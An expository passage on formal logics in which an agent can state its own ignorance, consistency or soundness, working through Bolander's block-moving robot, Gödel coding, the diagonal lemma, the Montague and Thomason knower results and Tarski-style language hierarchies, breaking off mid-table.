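# Logics in which a system can state its own limits without contradiction

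## What a system may want to say about its own limits

A formal system can contain sentences about what it knows, what it can prove, or whether its conclusions contradict one another. A *limit statement* is a sentence in which a system describes something that it does not know, cannot prove or cannot check about itself. Ordinary predicate logic can express many such sentences, but the most obvious way of writing them tends to produce either a contradiction or a sentence that the system cannot prove. Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski found the basic obstacles in the 1930s, while working on the foundations of mathematics and the theory of truth. Artificial intelligence researchers met the same obstacles later, when they began to represent a machine's knowledge as a set of logical sentences and wanted some of those sentences to be about the machine itself. The proposed remedies, each of which gives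 up something different, include languages divided into levels, sentences without a truth value, logics that tolerate contradictions, and probabilities in place of outright assertion.

### The robot and the striped block

*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander 2003) describes a robot that moves blocks about on a floor. Its knowledge base, the stock of sentences from which it plans, holds three facts: the black block is on the floor, the dotted block is on the black block, and the white block is on the floor. Someone then adds a striped block without updating the knowledge base, and a user asks the robot to put it on top of the dotted one. The robot should ask the user where the striped block is, but it has no reason to ask unless it can register that this information is missing. Its three sentences don't help it do so, because they describe only the blocks and not what the robot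 knows.

A system cannot establish that it is ignorant of something just by failing to find it in its knowledge base, because stored facts imply other facts. A robot that has stored "the dotted block is on the black block" and "if one thing is on another, the other is not on it" can work out that the black block is not on the dotted one, although that sentence is not stored. Being ignorant about the striped block therefore means that the robot can derive nothing about it, and stating this requires a language that can describe the robot's own knowledge.

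Four limit statements raise most of the difficulties. The robot needs the *ignorance statement*, "I know nothing about the striped block", to prompt a question or a search. The *consistency statement* is "I never prove (or believe) both a sentence and its negation". In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a robot with one contradiction in its knowledge base could derive both that the striped block is on the floor and that it is not, and could justify any plan. A system that could establish its own consistency would have some reason to rely on its conclusions taken together.

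The *soundness statement*, "whatever I prove is true", is stronger, because a knowledge base that wrongly places the white block on the black one may be consistent and still prove falsehoods. A system needs soundness to act on a proof without rechecking the steps, since it must get from "I have proved that this plan works" to "this plan works". The last statement is the *knower sentence*, which is equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". (Replacing knowledge with truth gives the *liar sentence*, "this sentence is not true".) The robot doesn't need the knower sentence to move blocks, but the sentence matters because a language rich enough for general statements about the robot's knowledge usually contains it, even if nobody put it there.

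### Theories, proofs and arithmetic

A *theory* is a set of axioms with rules of inference, together with everything that follows from them. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The robot's reasoning about the black block is a short example:

1. On(dotted, black). Axiom.
2. ∀x ∀y (On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x)). Axiom.
3. On(dotted, black) → ¬On(black, dotted). An instance of line 2.
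4. ¬On(black, dotted). From lines 1 and 3, by the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B".

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence φ and its negation ¬φ. A theory that proves every sentence is *trivial*, and in classical logic every inconsistent theory is trivial.

A theory of arithmetic is useful to a block-moving robot because numbers make good names for sentences. The usual minimum is *Robinson arithmetic*, or *Q*. Its axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, that every number except 0 is a successor, and that sums and products follow the familiar step-by-step rules. Q proves every correct calculation with particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, but hardly any generalisations. For example, it does not prove that x + y always equals y + x. *Peano arithmetic*, or *PA*, adds induction, the principle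 that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n has it, then every number has it. PA contains one such axiom for each property that its language can express.

Although Q is weak, it has one strength on which all the rest depends. For any relation between numbers that a computer program can decide, there is an arithmetical formula that Q proves in each case where the relation holds and refutes in each case where it fails.

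### Sentences as numbers

The *code* of a sentence is a number, or a term for that number, that names the sentence. An article in Nautilus works through a very small case. Let the symbol "0" have the number 6 and the symbol "=" the number 5. The formula "0 = 0" then gives the sequence 6, 5, 6. Take the first three primes, raise each to the number in its place, and multiply:

2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 64 × 243 × 15,625 = 243,000,000.

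A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the formula by counting how many times 2, 3 and 5 each divide the number.

Now let the negation sign have the number 1. The formula "¬ 0 = 0" gives 1, 6, 5, 6, and its code is 2¹ × 3⁶ × 5⁵ × 7⁶ = 536,038,256,250. A program can check that this number codes the negation of the formula with code 243,000,000, so Q can prove it. A fact about grammar has become a fact about two numbers. Call the relation Neg, and let K(x) stand for "the robot knows the sentence with code x". Bolander's version of the consistency statement then takes one line:

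∀x ∀y (Neg(x, y) → ¬(K(x) ∧ K(y))).

The choice of coding hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) suggests thinking of codes as quotation marks, which may help readers who dislike the large numbers. Unlike ordinary quotation marks, arithmetic coding also lets the theory prove things about the quoted sentences.

Proofs have codes too, since a proof is a sequence of formulas, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (2024) points out. For theories such as Q and PA, a program can check whether x codes a proof of the sentence with code y. "The sentence with code y is provable" is then the arithmetical claim that some such x exists. PA can therefore express its own consistency using only the vocabulary of arithmetic.

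Bolander treats the ignorance statement in the same way. He defines About(x, c) to hold when x codes a sentence in which the name c occurs, which a program can decide by scanning the sentence. "The striped block is on the dotted block" is about the striped block by this test, and so is its negation, while "the black block is on the dotted block" is not. The ignorance statement becomes

∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬K(x)).

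### Predicate or operator

In these formulas K is a *predicate*. Like "is heavy", it attaches to a name, in this case the code of a sentence. Logicians have more commonly treated K as an *operator*, at least since Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962. An operator, like "not", is placed before a sentence to form a longer one. The choice makes no visible difference while the robot deals with one sentence at a time. For example, "The robot knows that it does not know that the striped block is on the white one" is written K¬K On(striped, white) either way.

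Predicates and operators differ in how they handle general claims. Logic uses variables to make general claims, and a variable takes the place of a name. K(x) is therefore grammatical if K is a predicate. If K is an operator and x is a variable of this kind, "K x" is as ungrammatical as "not Peter".

Operators do allow a partial ignorance statement. One can write that for every object x the robot does not know that x is on the striped block, does not know that it is not, and likewise for the striped block being on x. That covers position. Weight, colour and ownership would each need a further clause, and the list has no natural end. "Some of my beliefs are false" fares worse. With B for belief, the predicate version is

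∃x (B(x) ∧ ¬True(x)).

Without a variable that ranges over beliefs, a system could say that at least one of its beliefs is false only by writing "either I believe p and p is false, or I believe q and q is false, or ..." through every sentence of the language. Bolander considers introducing a new operator whenever such a need arises, but rejects this, arguing that an agent should not need a new logic each time it needs to make a new kind of statement.

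About a decade after the thesis, Bolander told Muehlhauser in *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection* that he had come to prefer operators to predicates, partly because operators keep paradoxical sentences out of the language and partly because reasoning with them often takes less computation. He left open whether agents with strong powers of introspection would be worse off without the sentences that operators exclude. He also said that quantifying over beliefs with operators takes at least first-order modal logic, which combines operators with variables for objects. This narrows the gap between operators and predicates, though perhaps less than it seems. Those variables range over objects such as blocks, so one still has to add names for sentences and a way to get from a name back to its sentence. The thesis notes that operator languages with suitable additions of this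 kind run into the same inconsistencies as predicates do, so the inconsistencies seem to come from the expressive power rather than the notation.

### How a sentence comes to be about itself

Self-reference can arise unintentionally. Bolander (2005) argues in *Self-reference and Logic* that if a language can refer to each of its own sentences, and one of those sentences refers to all of them, then that sentence refers to itself. The ignorance statement comes close to this pattern. It covers every sentence that contains the name "striped", including itself, so a robot that claims to know the statement contradicts itself.

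The *diagonal lemma* makes the phenomenon general. For every formula γ(x) with one free variable there is a sentence β such that

Q proves β ↔ γ(⌜β⌝),

where ⌜β⌝ is the code of β. Whatever property one can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself.

The obvious way to build β fails. A sentence cannot simply contain its own code, because under the usual coding the written-out code is longer than the sentence. Programmers know the problem from the exercise of writing a program that prints its own text. The program cannot hold its full text as a quotation, since the quotation would have to include itself. The solution is to quote only a part and to add an instruction that uses the quoted part twice, once inside quotation marks and once outside. English allows the same trick, which goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine:

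"yields a sentence that I do not know when it follows its own quotation" yields a sentence that I do not know when it follows its own quotation.

The displayed sentence is about the sentence we get by writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation. That is the displayed sentence itself, so it refers to itself without using the words "this sentence". It is true exactly if the speaker does not know it.

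The formal construction follows the same plan. Let d be the function that takes the code of a formula φ(x), puts that code in place of x, and returns the code of the resulting sentence φ(⌜φ⌝). A program can compute d, so some formula D(x, y) represents "y is the value of d for x" in Q. Define

α(x) as ∀y (D(x, y) → γ(y)), and β as α(⌜α⌝).

The formula α(x) means that the result of applying d to x has the property γ. Let β be the sentence α(⌜α⌝). The function d maps the code of α to the code of β, and Q proves that this is the only value d has there. Hence β holds if and only if γ(⌜β⌝) does.

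When γ(x) is ¬K(x), the lemma gives the knower sentence. Strictly, it gives only an equivalence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a sentence is not strictly self-referential but behaves mathematically as if it were. That is enough to derive contradictions. A designer cannot avoid the knower sentence by agreeing never to write it, because the language of arithmetic with a predicate K already contains it. If K is a bare operator, the construction cannot start, because "¬K x" is not a formula.

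### Truth, proof, knowledge, belief and probability

So far K has no fixed meaning, and the same formula can be harmless under one reading and lead to contradiction under another. If K stands for truth, it should satisfy the *truth schema*: for every sentence φ, the sentence φ is true if and only if φ. If K stands for provability in a theory, neither direction of that equivalence is guaranteed. Some truths may have no proof, and the claim that everything provable is true is the soundness statement. Knowledge implies truth by definition but is usually incomplete. Belief guarantees neither truth nor completeness, so it is reasonable to say "some of my beliefs are false", whereas "some of what I know is false" makes no sense.

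The status of the principle "if K(⌜φ⌝), then φ" depends on how K is read. Theories of knowledge include it as an axiom, almost without discussion. But when K means provability in PA, Löb's theorem implies that PA proves the principle only for those φ that it already proves.

Bolander counts an agent as knowing φ if the agent's theory proves K(⌜φ⌝). This notion is idealised, since it credits the agent with everything it could derive given unlimited time. Knowing φ in this sense also does not guarantee that φ is true unless the axioms are true.

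Unlike the other four, probability comes in degrees. A system can give the sentence "the striped block is on the floor" a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1 without contradicting itself, whereas a system that asserted both sentences would be inconsistent. Bolander leaves probability out of the thesis but grants that agents with unreliable observations may need it.

### What counts as success

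A framework for limit statements must meet three standards. Its language must contain the statement. The theory must stay consistent with the statement added or, in a logic where a contradiction does not imply everything, at least non-trivial. And the system must be able to draw useful conclusions from the statement. For example, the robot should be able to derive from the ignorance statement that it does not know whether the striped block is on the dotted one, so that it has a reason to ask.

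A theory of knowledge can easily be consistent but prove too little to be useful. Bolander gives a theory with the axioms of Q and two more, which state that the robot knows that the dotted block is on the black block and knows that no two things are on each other. This theory does not prove that the robot knows that the black block is not on the dotted one. The four-line proof given earlier does not work here, because no axiom connects knowledge of one sentence with knowledge of another. To make it work, Bolander has to add that the robot knows the theorems of predicate logic, and that if it knows "if φ then ψ" and knows φ, it knows ψ. Such additions make a theory of knowledge useful, but enough of them together make it inconsistent.

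A limit statement can fail in three different ways, which popular accounts often confuse. First, the language may be unable to express it. A simple operator language cannot express "Some of my beliefs are false", and the language of arithmetic cannot express "true sentence of arithmetic", because by Tarski's theorem no formula picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences. Second, the theory may be able to express the statement but not prove it. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency statement. This is not a paradox, and a stronger theory can prove the statement. Third, the statement, or the principles that govern it, may lead to a contradiction. For example, adding to Q a truth predicate with the truth schema for every sentence produces an inconsistent theory.

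The sentence "this statement is unprovable" resembles the liar sentence but is not paradoxical, although Scientific American introduces Gödel's proof with the liar and describes it as constructing paradoxical statements. If a theory that proves only truths proved the sentence, it would have proved a falsehood, so the theory does not prove it, and the sentence is true. No contradiction follows, because no principle leads from "φ is true" to "φ is provable". For the liar sentence, the truth schema does supply the corresponding step, so its truth and its falsity each imply the other. Gödel's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it, concerns consistent systems that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic. Wolchover (2026) therefore overstates it in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean* by writing that no formal system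 of mathematics can be complete. Arithmetic with addition but without multiplication is too weak for the theorem to apply, and Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that it is complete.

The knower sentence shows how close an unprovable statement is to a contradictory one. Bolander states it as "Mr. X does not know this sentence". If Mr. X knew the sentence, it would be true, because what he knows is true, and so he would not know it. Hence he does not know it, and the sentence is true. So far the result resembles Gödel's, in that Mr. X can express a truth that he can never know, though a Mr. Y may know it without difficulty. The contradiction appears only if Mr. X can follow the argument himself and so come to know its conclusion, which is the sentence in question. To follow it he has to know, among other things, that whatever he knows is true.

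## Finding which assumptions contradict each other

The ignorance statement looks harmless, but it produces a contradiction in eight lines. Write φ for ∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬K(x)), and let Kφ be short for K(⌜φ⌝). Suppose that the robot knows φ and that whatever it knows is true. Bolander then derives:

1. Kφ. The robot knows the ignorance statement.
2. Kφ → φ. What the robot knows is true.
3. φ. From 1 and 2.
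4. ∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬K(x)). Line 3 written out.
5. About(⌜φ⌝, striped) → ¬Kφ. Line 4 applied to φ itself.
6. About(⌜φ⌝, striped). Q proves this, because the name "striped" occurs in φ.
7. ¬Kφ. From 5 and 6.
8. Kφ ∧ ¬Kφ. From 1 and 7.

The problem arises at line 5, where the statement applies to itself. The derivation shows that the robot cannot know φ if everything it knows is true. It does not show that φ is false, because the robot may really know nothing about the striped block, and an onlooker may know this about the robot. Bolander compares φ to the remark "I know only two things about Malaysia", which seems to be a third piece of knowledge about Malaysia unless one is careful with the word "about". He eventually repairs the ignorance statement by redefining About.

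Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives a smaller case of the same kind. An agent has exactly two beliefs, and then comes to believe that it has exactly two. It now has three, so the new belief is false. If it had instead come to believe that it has at least two beliefs, the new belief would have been true. Adding a true statement about a set of beliefs to that set can make the statement false, and it is not always obvious in advance when this will happen.

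### The introspection principles

Line 2 is an instance of a general principle about knowledge. Bolander works with seven such *introspection principles* and the truth schema. In the table, "the agent knows" can also mean "the agent believes".

| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Kφ → φ | What the agent knows is true. |
| A2 | K(Kφ → φ) | The agent knows that if it knows φ, then φ. |
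| A3 | Kφ, if φ is a theorem of Q | The agent knows logic and basic arithmetic. |
| A4 | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | If the agent knows "if φ then ψ" and knows φ, it knows ψ. |
| A5 | ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ) | The agent never knows both a sentence and its negation. |
| A6 | Kφ → KKφ | If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. |
| A7 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not. |
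| Truth schema | Kφ ↔ φ | The agent knows φ if and only if φ is true. |

Each line is a schema, with one axiom for every sentence φ (and ψ). The numbering is not standard. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge and Belief*, for example, lists the same ideas in a different order.

Several of the principles are limit statements applied to one sentence at a time. A5 corresponds to the consistency statement and A1 to the soundness statement, with "know" in place of "prove". A2 goes further than A1, since an agent may know only truths without knowing that it does. Under A7, if the robot does not know where the striped block is, it knows that it does not know. For belief, A1 is unrealistic, but Bolander considers A2 to A7 natural. A2 is perhaps the least natural of these, since it is hard to reconcile with the modest belief that some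 of one's beliefs are false.

A3 covers logical truths about blocks as well as sums, because these truths are also theorems of Q when the language contains names for blocks. An agent that satisfies A3 therefore knows that the striped block is either on the floor or not on the floor. Under Bolander's test, that sentence is about the striped block. The ignorance statement is then false even without self-reference, and a designer has to read "nothing" as "nothing beyond logic".

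A1 implies A5, because if the agent knew both φ and ¬φ, both would be true. The truth schema implies all seven principles. For instance, A7 is the right-to-left half of the schema applied to the sentence ¬Kφ.

### Tarski's theorem

From here on, let β be the knower sentence, for which Q proves β ↔ ¬Kβ. If a designer adds the truth schema to Q, three lines are enough:

1. β ↔ ¬Kβ. Diagonal lemma.
2. Kβ ↔ β. Truth schema.
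3. Kβ ↔ ¬Kβ. From 1 and 2.

This is a version of Tarski's theorem. With K read as knowledge, it rules out an agent whose knowledge is both correct and complete. Either half of the schema is consistent by itself. "If Kφ then φ" holds for an agent that knows nothing, and "if φ then Kφ" holds for one that believes every sentence. Bolander remarks that this result never worried AI researchers much, since nobody expected to build an omniscient agent. The results of Montague and Thomason caused more concern because they need only principles that an ordinary agent might be expected to satisfy.

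### Montague's theorem

The logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the knower paradox in 1960, although Thomas Bradwardine had discussed a version of it in the Middle Ages. In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim describes Kaplan and Montague's version as a purified form of the surprise examination paradox, in which a teacher tells pupils that they will have an examination on a day they will not know beforehand. In 1963 Montague turned the paradox into a theorem by proving that Q together with A1 to A4 is inconsistent.

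Bolander's simplified version of the proof goes through one argument twice. The left column below is an argument about the world, and it shows that the agent does not know β. The right column is the same argument with K in front of every line.

| Step | About the world | Inside the agent's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β → ¬Kβ (diagonal lemma) | K(β → ¬Kβ) (A3) |
| 2 | Kβ → β (A1) | K(Kβ → β) (A2) |
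| 3 | (Kβ → β) → ((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ) (logic) | K((Kβ → β) → ((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ)) (A3) |
| 4 | (β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ (from 2 and 3) | K((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ) (from 2 and 3 by A4) |
| 5 | ¬Kβ (from 1 and 4) | K¬Kβ (from 1 and 4 by A4) |

Step 3 is a truth of propositional logic. If Kβ implies β, and β implies ¬Kβ, then Kβ implies its own negation and must be false. Three more lines complete the proof:

6. K(¬Kβ → β). A3, since Q proves ¬Kβ → β.
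7. Kβ. From K¬Kβ and line 6, by A4.
8. Kβ ∧ ¬Kβ. From line 7 and the end of the left column.

The argument in the left column, which anyone can follow, shows that Mr. X does not know the knower sentence. It leads to no contradiction on its own. In the right column, Mr. X follows the same argument himself, and he can take the second step only because of A2.

Perlis proves a variant with fewer principles. He keeps A1 and replaces the rest with a rule of inference that lets the theory conclude Kφ whenever it proves φ. The derivation in the left column proves ¬Kβ, which is equivalent to β, so the theory proves β. By the rule, it then proves Kβ, which contradicts ¬Kβ. The proof does not use A4, so deleting A4 does not remove the contradiction if this rule stays in place.

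Whether the rule is reasonable depends on whose theory it is, a distinction Perlis also draws. If the theory is an onlooker's description of the robot, the onlooker can prove things the robot does not know. If the theory is the robot's own reasoning, the robot has concluded everything the theory proves, and it would be odd for the robot to deny knowing it.

### Weaker assumptions about belief

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that the theory Q with A2 to A6 is also inconsistent, so giving up A1 on the grounds that beliefs can be false does not remove the contradiction. The right column and lines 6 and 7 of Montague's proof never use A1, so A2 to A4 already give K¬Kβ and Kβ. These could consistently describe an agent that believes β but wrongly believes that it does not. A6 then turns Kβ into KKβ, so the agent believes both Kβ and ¬Kβ, which A5 forbids.

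Thomason's own formulation, as Perlis reports it, does not include A5, and it implies that the agent believes every sentence. Deleting A5 would make the onlooker's theory consistent, but the agent it describes would be useless.

According to *Namely-Riders*, Thomason concluded from this result that representational theories of mind, such as Jerry Fodor's, must be inconsistent when fully worked out. These theories explain belief through sentences in a "language of thought". The theorem supports his conclusion only for thinkers who satisfy A2 to A6, which people do not, since they do not believe every theorem of arithmetic.

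Bolander adds a result that assumes no connection at all between belief and truth, not even that the agent believes its beliefs to be true. An agent that satisfies both A6 and A7 has *perfect introspection*: it may be ignorant about the world, but it always knows what it believes and what it does not. Q with A3 to A7 is inconsistent:

1. K(β → ¬Kβ). A3.
2. Kβ → K¬Kβ. From 1 by A4.
3. Kβ → KKβ. A6.
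4. ¬Kβ. By 2 and 3, believing β would mean believing both Kβ and ¬Kβ, which A5 excludes.
5. K¬Kβ. From 4 by A7.
6. K(¬Kβ → β). A3.
7. Kβ. From 5 and 6 by A4, contradicting 4.

The damaging step is line 5. At line 4 the agent lacks a belief, and by A7 it then believes that it lacks it. What it now believes is equivalent to β.

### Which assumption to drop

| Inconsistent with Q | Result | Step that leads to the contradiction |
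|---|---|---|
| Truth schema | Tarski | Kβ ↔ β turns β ↔ ¬Kβ into Kβ ↔ ¬Kβ |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | Montague | A2 lets the agent repeat the proof of ¬Kβ |
| A2, A3, A4, A5, A6 | Thomason | A6 adds KKβ to K¬Kβ |
| A3, A4, A5, A6, A7 | Bolander | A7 turns ¬Kβ into K¬Kβ |
| A1, A3, A4, A7 | Left column of Montague's proof, plus A7 | A7 turns ¬Kβ into K¬Kβ |

Bolander lists the first four combinations. The fifth follows from lines already given. A1 yields ¬Kβ, A7 turns this into K¬Kβ, and A3 and A4 then yield Kβ. A1 and A7 are both standard in logics of knowledge, and a designer who checked a theory against only the first four rows could miss this combination.

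To use the table, a designer finds every row whose principles the theory contains or implies, and removes at least one principle from each. A3 and A4 occur in every row except the first, so dropping either would resolve all the other rows. But these principles let the robot work out that the black block is not on the dotted one, so few designers will want to drop them. If a designer keeps both and drops the truth schema, there are three largest consistent combinations to choose from.

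The first combination keeps A1, A5 and A6 and gives up A2 and A7. It is consistent because it is satisfied by an agent that knows only the theorems of Q, everything that follows from its knowledge by A4, and Kψ for each ψ that it knows. Everything this agent knows is true, so A1 and A5 hold, and the other principles hold by construction. The second combination keeps A2, A5 and A7. An agent that knows every truth of arithmetic but believes that it believes nothing would satisfy it, though A7 then holds rather trivially. Every agent that satisfies the second combination believes β while believing that it does not believe β. The third combination keeps A2, A6 and A7 and forces the agent to believe everything.

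Only the first combination looks usable, but losing A2 and A7 is awkward. Without A2, the robot cannot in general know that its knowledge is sound. Without A7, a robot that does not know where the striped block is cannot in general know that it does not know, and that ability was the reason for giving it a way to talk about its knowledge. Even this combination suits only a theory that an onlooker holds about the robot. If the theory is the robot's own reasoning and Perlis's rule applies, A1 yields A2 and Montague's contradiction returns.

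It may therefore be better to keep all seven principles and restrict the sentences to which they apply, as Bolander does. Every proof in the table applies its principles to β or to sentences built from β, and nobody needs the robot to reason about β. One can also change the logic, but tolerating contradictions is not enough by itself, because Curry's paradox does not depend on negation.

### Whether operators escape

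Many researchers drew a different lesson from Montague's theorem and gave up the predicate K. Montague held that anyone who treats necessity as a predicate of sentences must sacrifice nearly all of modal logic, the logic of operators such as "necessarily" and "it is known that". He saw no such difficulty with an operator for necessity, and Hilary Putnam agreed. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, calls this view the current wisdom. The modal logic S5 gives it some support. S5 is consistent, even though it has operator versions of A1, A4 and A7 and a rule for inferring Kφ from any theorem φ. Its language has only bare operators and contains no knower sentence.

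The counter-reply is that the comparison is unfair, because the operator language is consistent only as long as it is less expressive. Bolander credits this point to Asher and Kamp's *The knower's paradox and representational theories of attitudes* (1986) and to the papers by Perlis and by Grim. Perlis argues that an agent with common sense needs to talk about substitution, as people do when they say "if you had said 'John is here' instead of 'Mr. Smith is here', I would have understood". He therefore adds an operator Sub(P, Q, A) to modal logic, equivalent to the sentence obtained by replacing every occurrence of A in P, except the last, with Q.

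The addition is inconsistent on its own. Take any sentence P and let N be ¬Sub(P, P, P). Then Sub(N, N, P) is equivalent to the result of replacing the first two occurrences of P in N with N, which is ¬Sub(N, N, P). So Sub(N, N, P) is equivalent to its own negation.

A defender of operators could object that this proves little. Sub both forms the new sentence and asserts it, so it acts as an unrestricted truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem already rules out. The argument also uses no knowledge operator. Perlis answers this objection with a second theorem, in which he adds a weakened truth predicate and a substitution function to a modal logic that has A1, A4 and the rule from φ to Kφ. The weakened predicate is known to be consistent in ordinary predicate logic because it treats a directly negated "True" differently.

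This time the contradiction depends on K. "K True(x)" is a grammatical formula even though "K x" is not, so there is a sentence β equivalent to ¬K True(⌜β⌝). In β, "True" stands inside K with no negation directly in front of it, so the weakening does not apply and the logic proves True(⌜β⌝) ↔ β. By the rule and A4, K True(⌜β⌝) is then equivalent to Kβ, so β is equivalent to ¬Kβ. A1 gives ¬Kβ, hence β, and the rule gives Kβ. This reply is much stronger than the first because the truth predicate was consistent until it was combined with the knowledge operator.

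Grim reaches a similar result without a truth predicate. He extends Q with variables that stand for sentences, and codes each formula with a closed sentence rather than a Gödel number. An operator can then apply to a sentence that encodes another sentence. Grim proves that the extension is consistent if Q is, and that the diagonal lemma holds in it for operators. With suitable principles for knowledge, the knower paradox follows.

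One may object that his operators are really predicates, since they treat a sentence as a name for something else. Grim partly agrees, but replies that the difference between predicates and operators then cannot just be that one attaches to names and the other to sentences. What matters is how much the language can express about its own sentences. The robot can therefore safely have all seven introspection principles in a bare operator language, but only by leaving out the general ignorance statement. If the designer adds names for sentences and a way to get from a name to what the sentence says, the language can express that statement, and the designer has to choose among the principles again.

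## Separating levels of language

The contradictions that Tarski, Montague and Thomason found all involve a predicate that applies to sentences containing that same predicate. Tarski ruled this out for truth by dividing the language into levels, so that "true" at each level applies only to sentences from lower levels. This let him keep classical logic and the truth schema. One can divide "known" in the same way. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, mentions a hierarchy of languages as a possible answer to Montague's result, and remarks that most people who treated necessity or belief as a predicate had ignored the problem.

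### Truth for the level below

Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic together with the robot's words for blocks. L₀ can describe its own grammar by means of codes, but it has no truth predicate. Adding a predicate T₁ that holds of exactly the codes of true L₀ sentences gives a richer language, L₁. Adding a predicate T₂ for the true sentences of L₁ gives L₂, and so on. "The striped block is on the floor" belongs to L₀, the claim that this sentence is true belongs to L₁, and the claim that the claim is true belongs to L₂. Each predicate has its own truth schema:

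T₁(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, for every sentence φ of L₀

T₂(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, for every sentence φ of L₁

The diagonal lemma still supplies a liar sentence λ in L₁, for which Q proves λ ↔ ¬T₁(⌜λ⌝). The next line of Tarski's derivation, T₁(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ, is no longer available, because λ contains T₁ and the schema for T₁ covers only sentences of L₀. Since T₁ holds of nothing outside L₀, the theory proves ¬T₁(⌜λ⌝) and therefore λ. The schema for T₂ then gives T₂(⌜λ⌝). The liar sentence is now an ordinary truth, namely that a certain sentence of L₁ is not a true sentence of L₀.

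In *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, Leonard describes the hierarchy as preventing anyone from formulating a liar sentence. This is slightly misleading, because λ is a well-formed sentence of L₁. As Kripke points out, the orthodox approach does not ban self-reference. It contains only a theorem that a classical language cannot include its own truth predicate.

### How the level above proves soundness

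The truth schema alone does not take a system very far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), adding the schema for T₁ to PA yields no new theorems of arithmetic, even if induction also applies to formulas that contain T₁. Each instance of the schema concerns one sentence, while the soundness statement concerns all of them. Logicians therefore turn the clauses of Tarski's definition of truth into axioms. Leaving the blocks aside, these are as follows, for all sentences in the language of PA:

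1. An equation between particular numbers is true if and only if it is correct.
2. ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
3. "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.
4. "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.
5. ∀v A(v) is true if and only if A(n) is true for every number n.
6. ∃v A(v) is true if and only if A(n) is true for some number n.

Call the theory CT if it consists of PA, these six axioms, and induction for formulas that contain T₁. Let Prov(x) mean that x codes a sentence that PA proves. CT can then carry out an argument that PA cannot:

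- Every axiom of PA is true. Most cases follow directly from the six axioms. For an induction axiom, suppose that A(0) is true, and that A(n + 1) is true whenever A(n) is. Induction on the property "A(n) is true" shows that A(n) is true for every n, so ∀v A(v) is true by axiom 5.
- The rules of inference preserve truth. For example, if A and "if A then B" are both true, then B is true.
- By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof is true. This is the soundness statement for PA, ∀x (Prov(x) → T₁(x)).
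- By axiom 2, a sentence and its negation are never both true, so PA never proves both. This is the consistency statement for PA.

The argument needs the extended induction. Without it, the six axioms prove nothing new about arithmetic. They also allow odd models, described by Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan in 1981, in which a long disjunction is true although every member of it is "0 ≠ 0". The length of this disjunction counts as a number in the model but is larger than every ordinary number. Axiom 4 removes one member at a time, so applying it repeatedly never reaches the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło that a seemingly small addition to the six axioms, the principle "every true disjunction, however long, has a true member", is enough to restore the soundness proof.

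The soundness proof will not reassure anyone who doubts PA, since CT assumes all of PA and more. A system that already relies on PA can use the proof to state that reliance in one sentence. But the system is then reasoning in CT, so the question of soundness arises for CT too. Some of CT's theorems contain T₁, so stating that all its theorems are true requires T₂. If CT is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency either. A theory with T₂ and matching axioms proves that CT is sound and consistent, but its own soundness has to be proved in a theory with T₃.

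### Levels beyond the finite ones

A hierarchy with a level for every natural number still cannot express some claims about truth. Kripke considers the sequence that begins with "snow is white" and continues with the statement that this sentence is true, then that the second sentence is true, and so on. Each sentence belongs to some finite level, but no finite level contains a truth predicate that covers them all, so "Every sentence in this sequence is true" needs a level above all the finite ones.

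Ordinals can index such levels. They start with the natural numbers and continue after all of them with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and further ordinals without end. The truth predicate with index ω applies to the sentences of every finite level, and the one with index ω + 1 also applies to sentences that contain the predicate with index ω. Kripke complained in 1975 that the literature had defined Tarski's hierarchy only for finite levels, and he found it technically difficult to extend the hierarchy further. Later work filled much of this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories whose truth predicates are indexed by ordinals or codes for ordinals, and notes that iterating CT in this way corresponds to ramified analysis, a theory that introduces sets of numbers in stages.

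The levels have to be built upwards from a base. Albert Visser studied a descending hierarchy, in which each truth predicate applies to sentences containing predicates with higher indices. The resulting theory has no model in which the numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. An upward hierarchy avoids this problem but has no top level. A particular theory has codes for only some of the ordinals, so the soundness of the whole theory lies beyond all of its levels.

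### The four test statements with levels

Let K₁ apply to the L₀ sentences that the robot knows, and K₂ to the L₁ sentences that it knows, where L₁ now contains K₁ as well as T₁. The four statements then take these forms:

| Statement | Form with levels | Lowest level | What it no longer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | ∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬K₁(x)) | L₁ | Knowledge about what the robot knows of the block |
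| Consistency | ∀x ∀y (Neg(x, y) → ¬(K₁(x) ∧ K₁(y))) | L₁, or L₀ if it concerns proofs in PA | Contradictions among beliefs that contain K₁ or T₁ |
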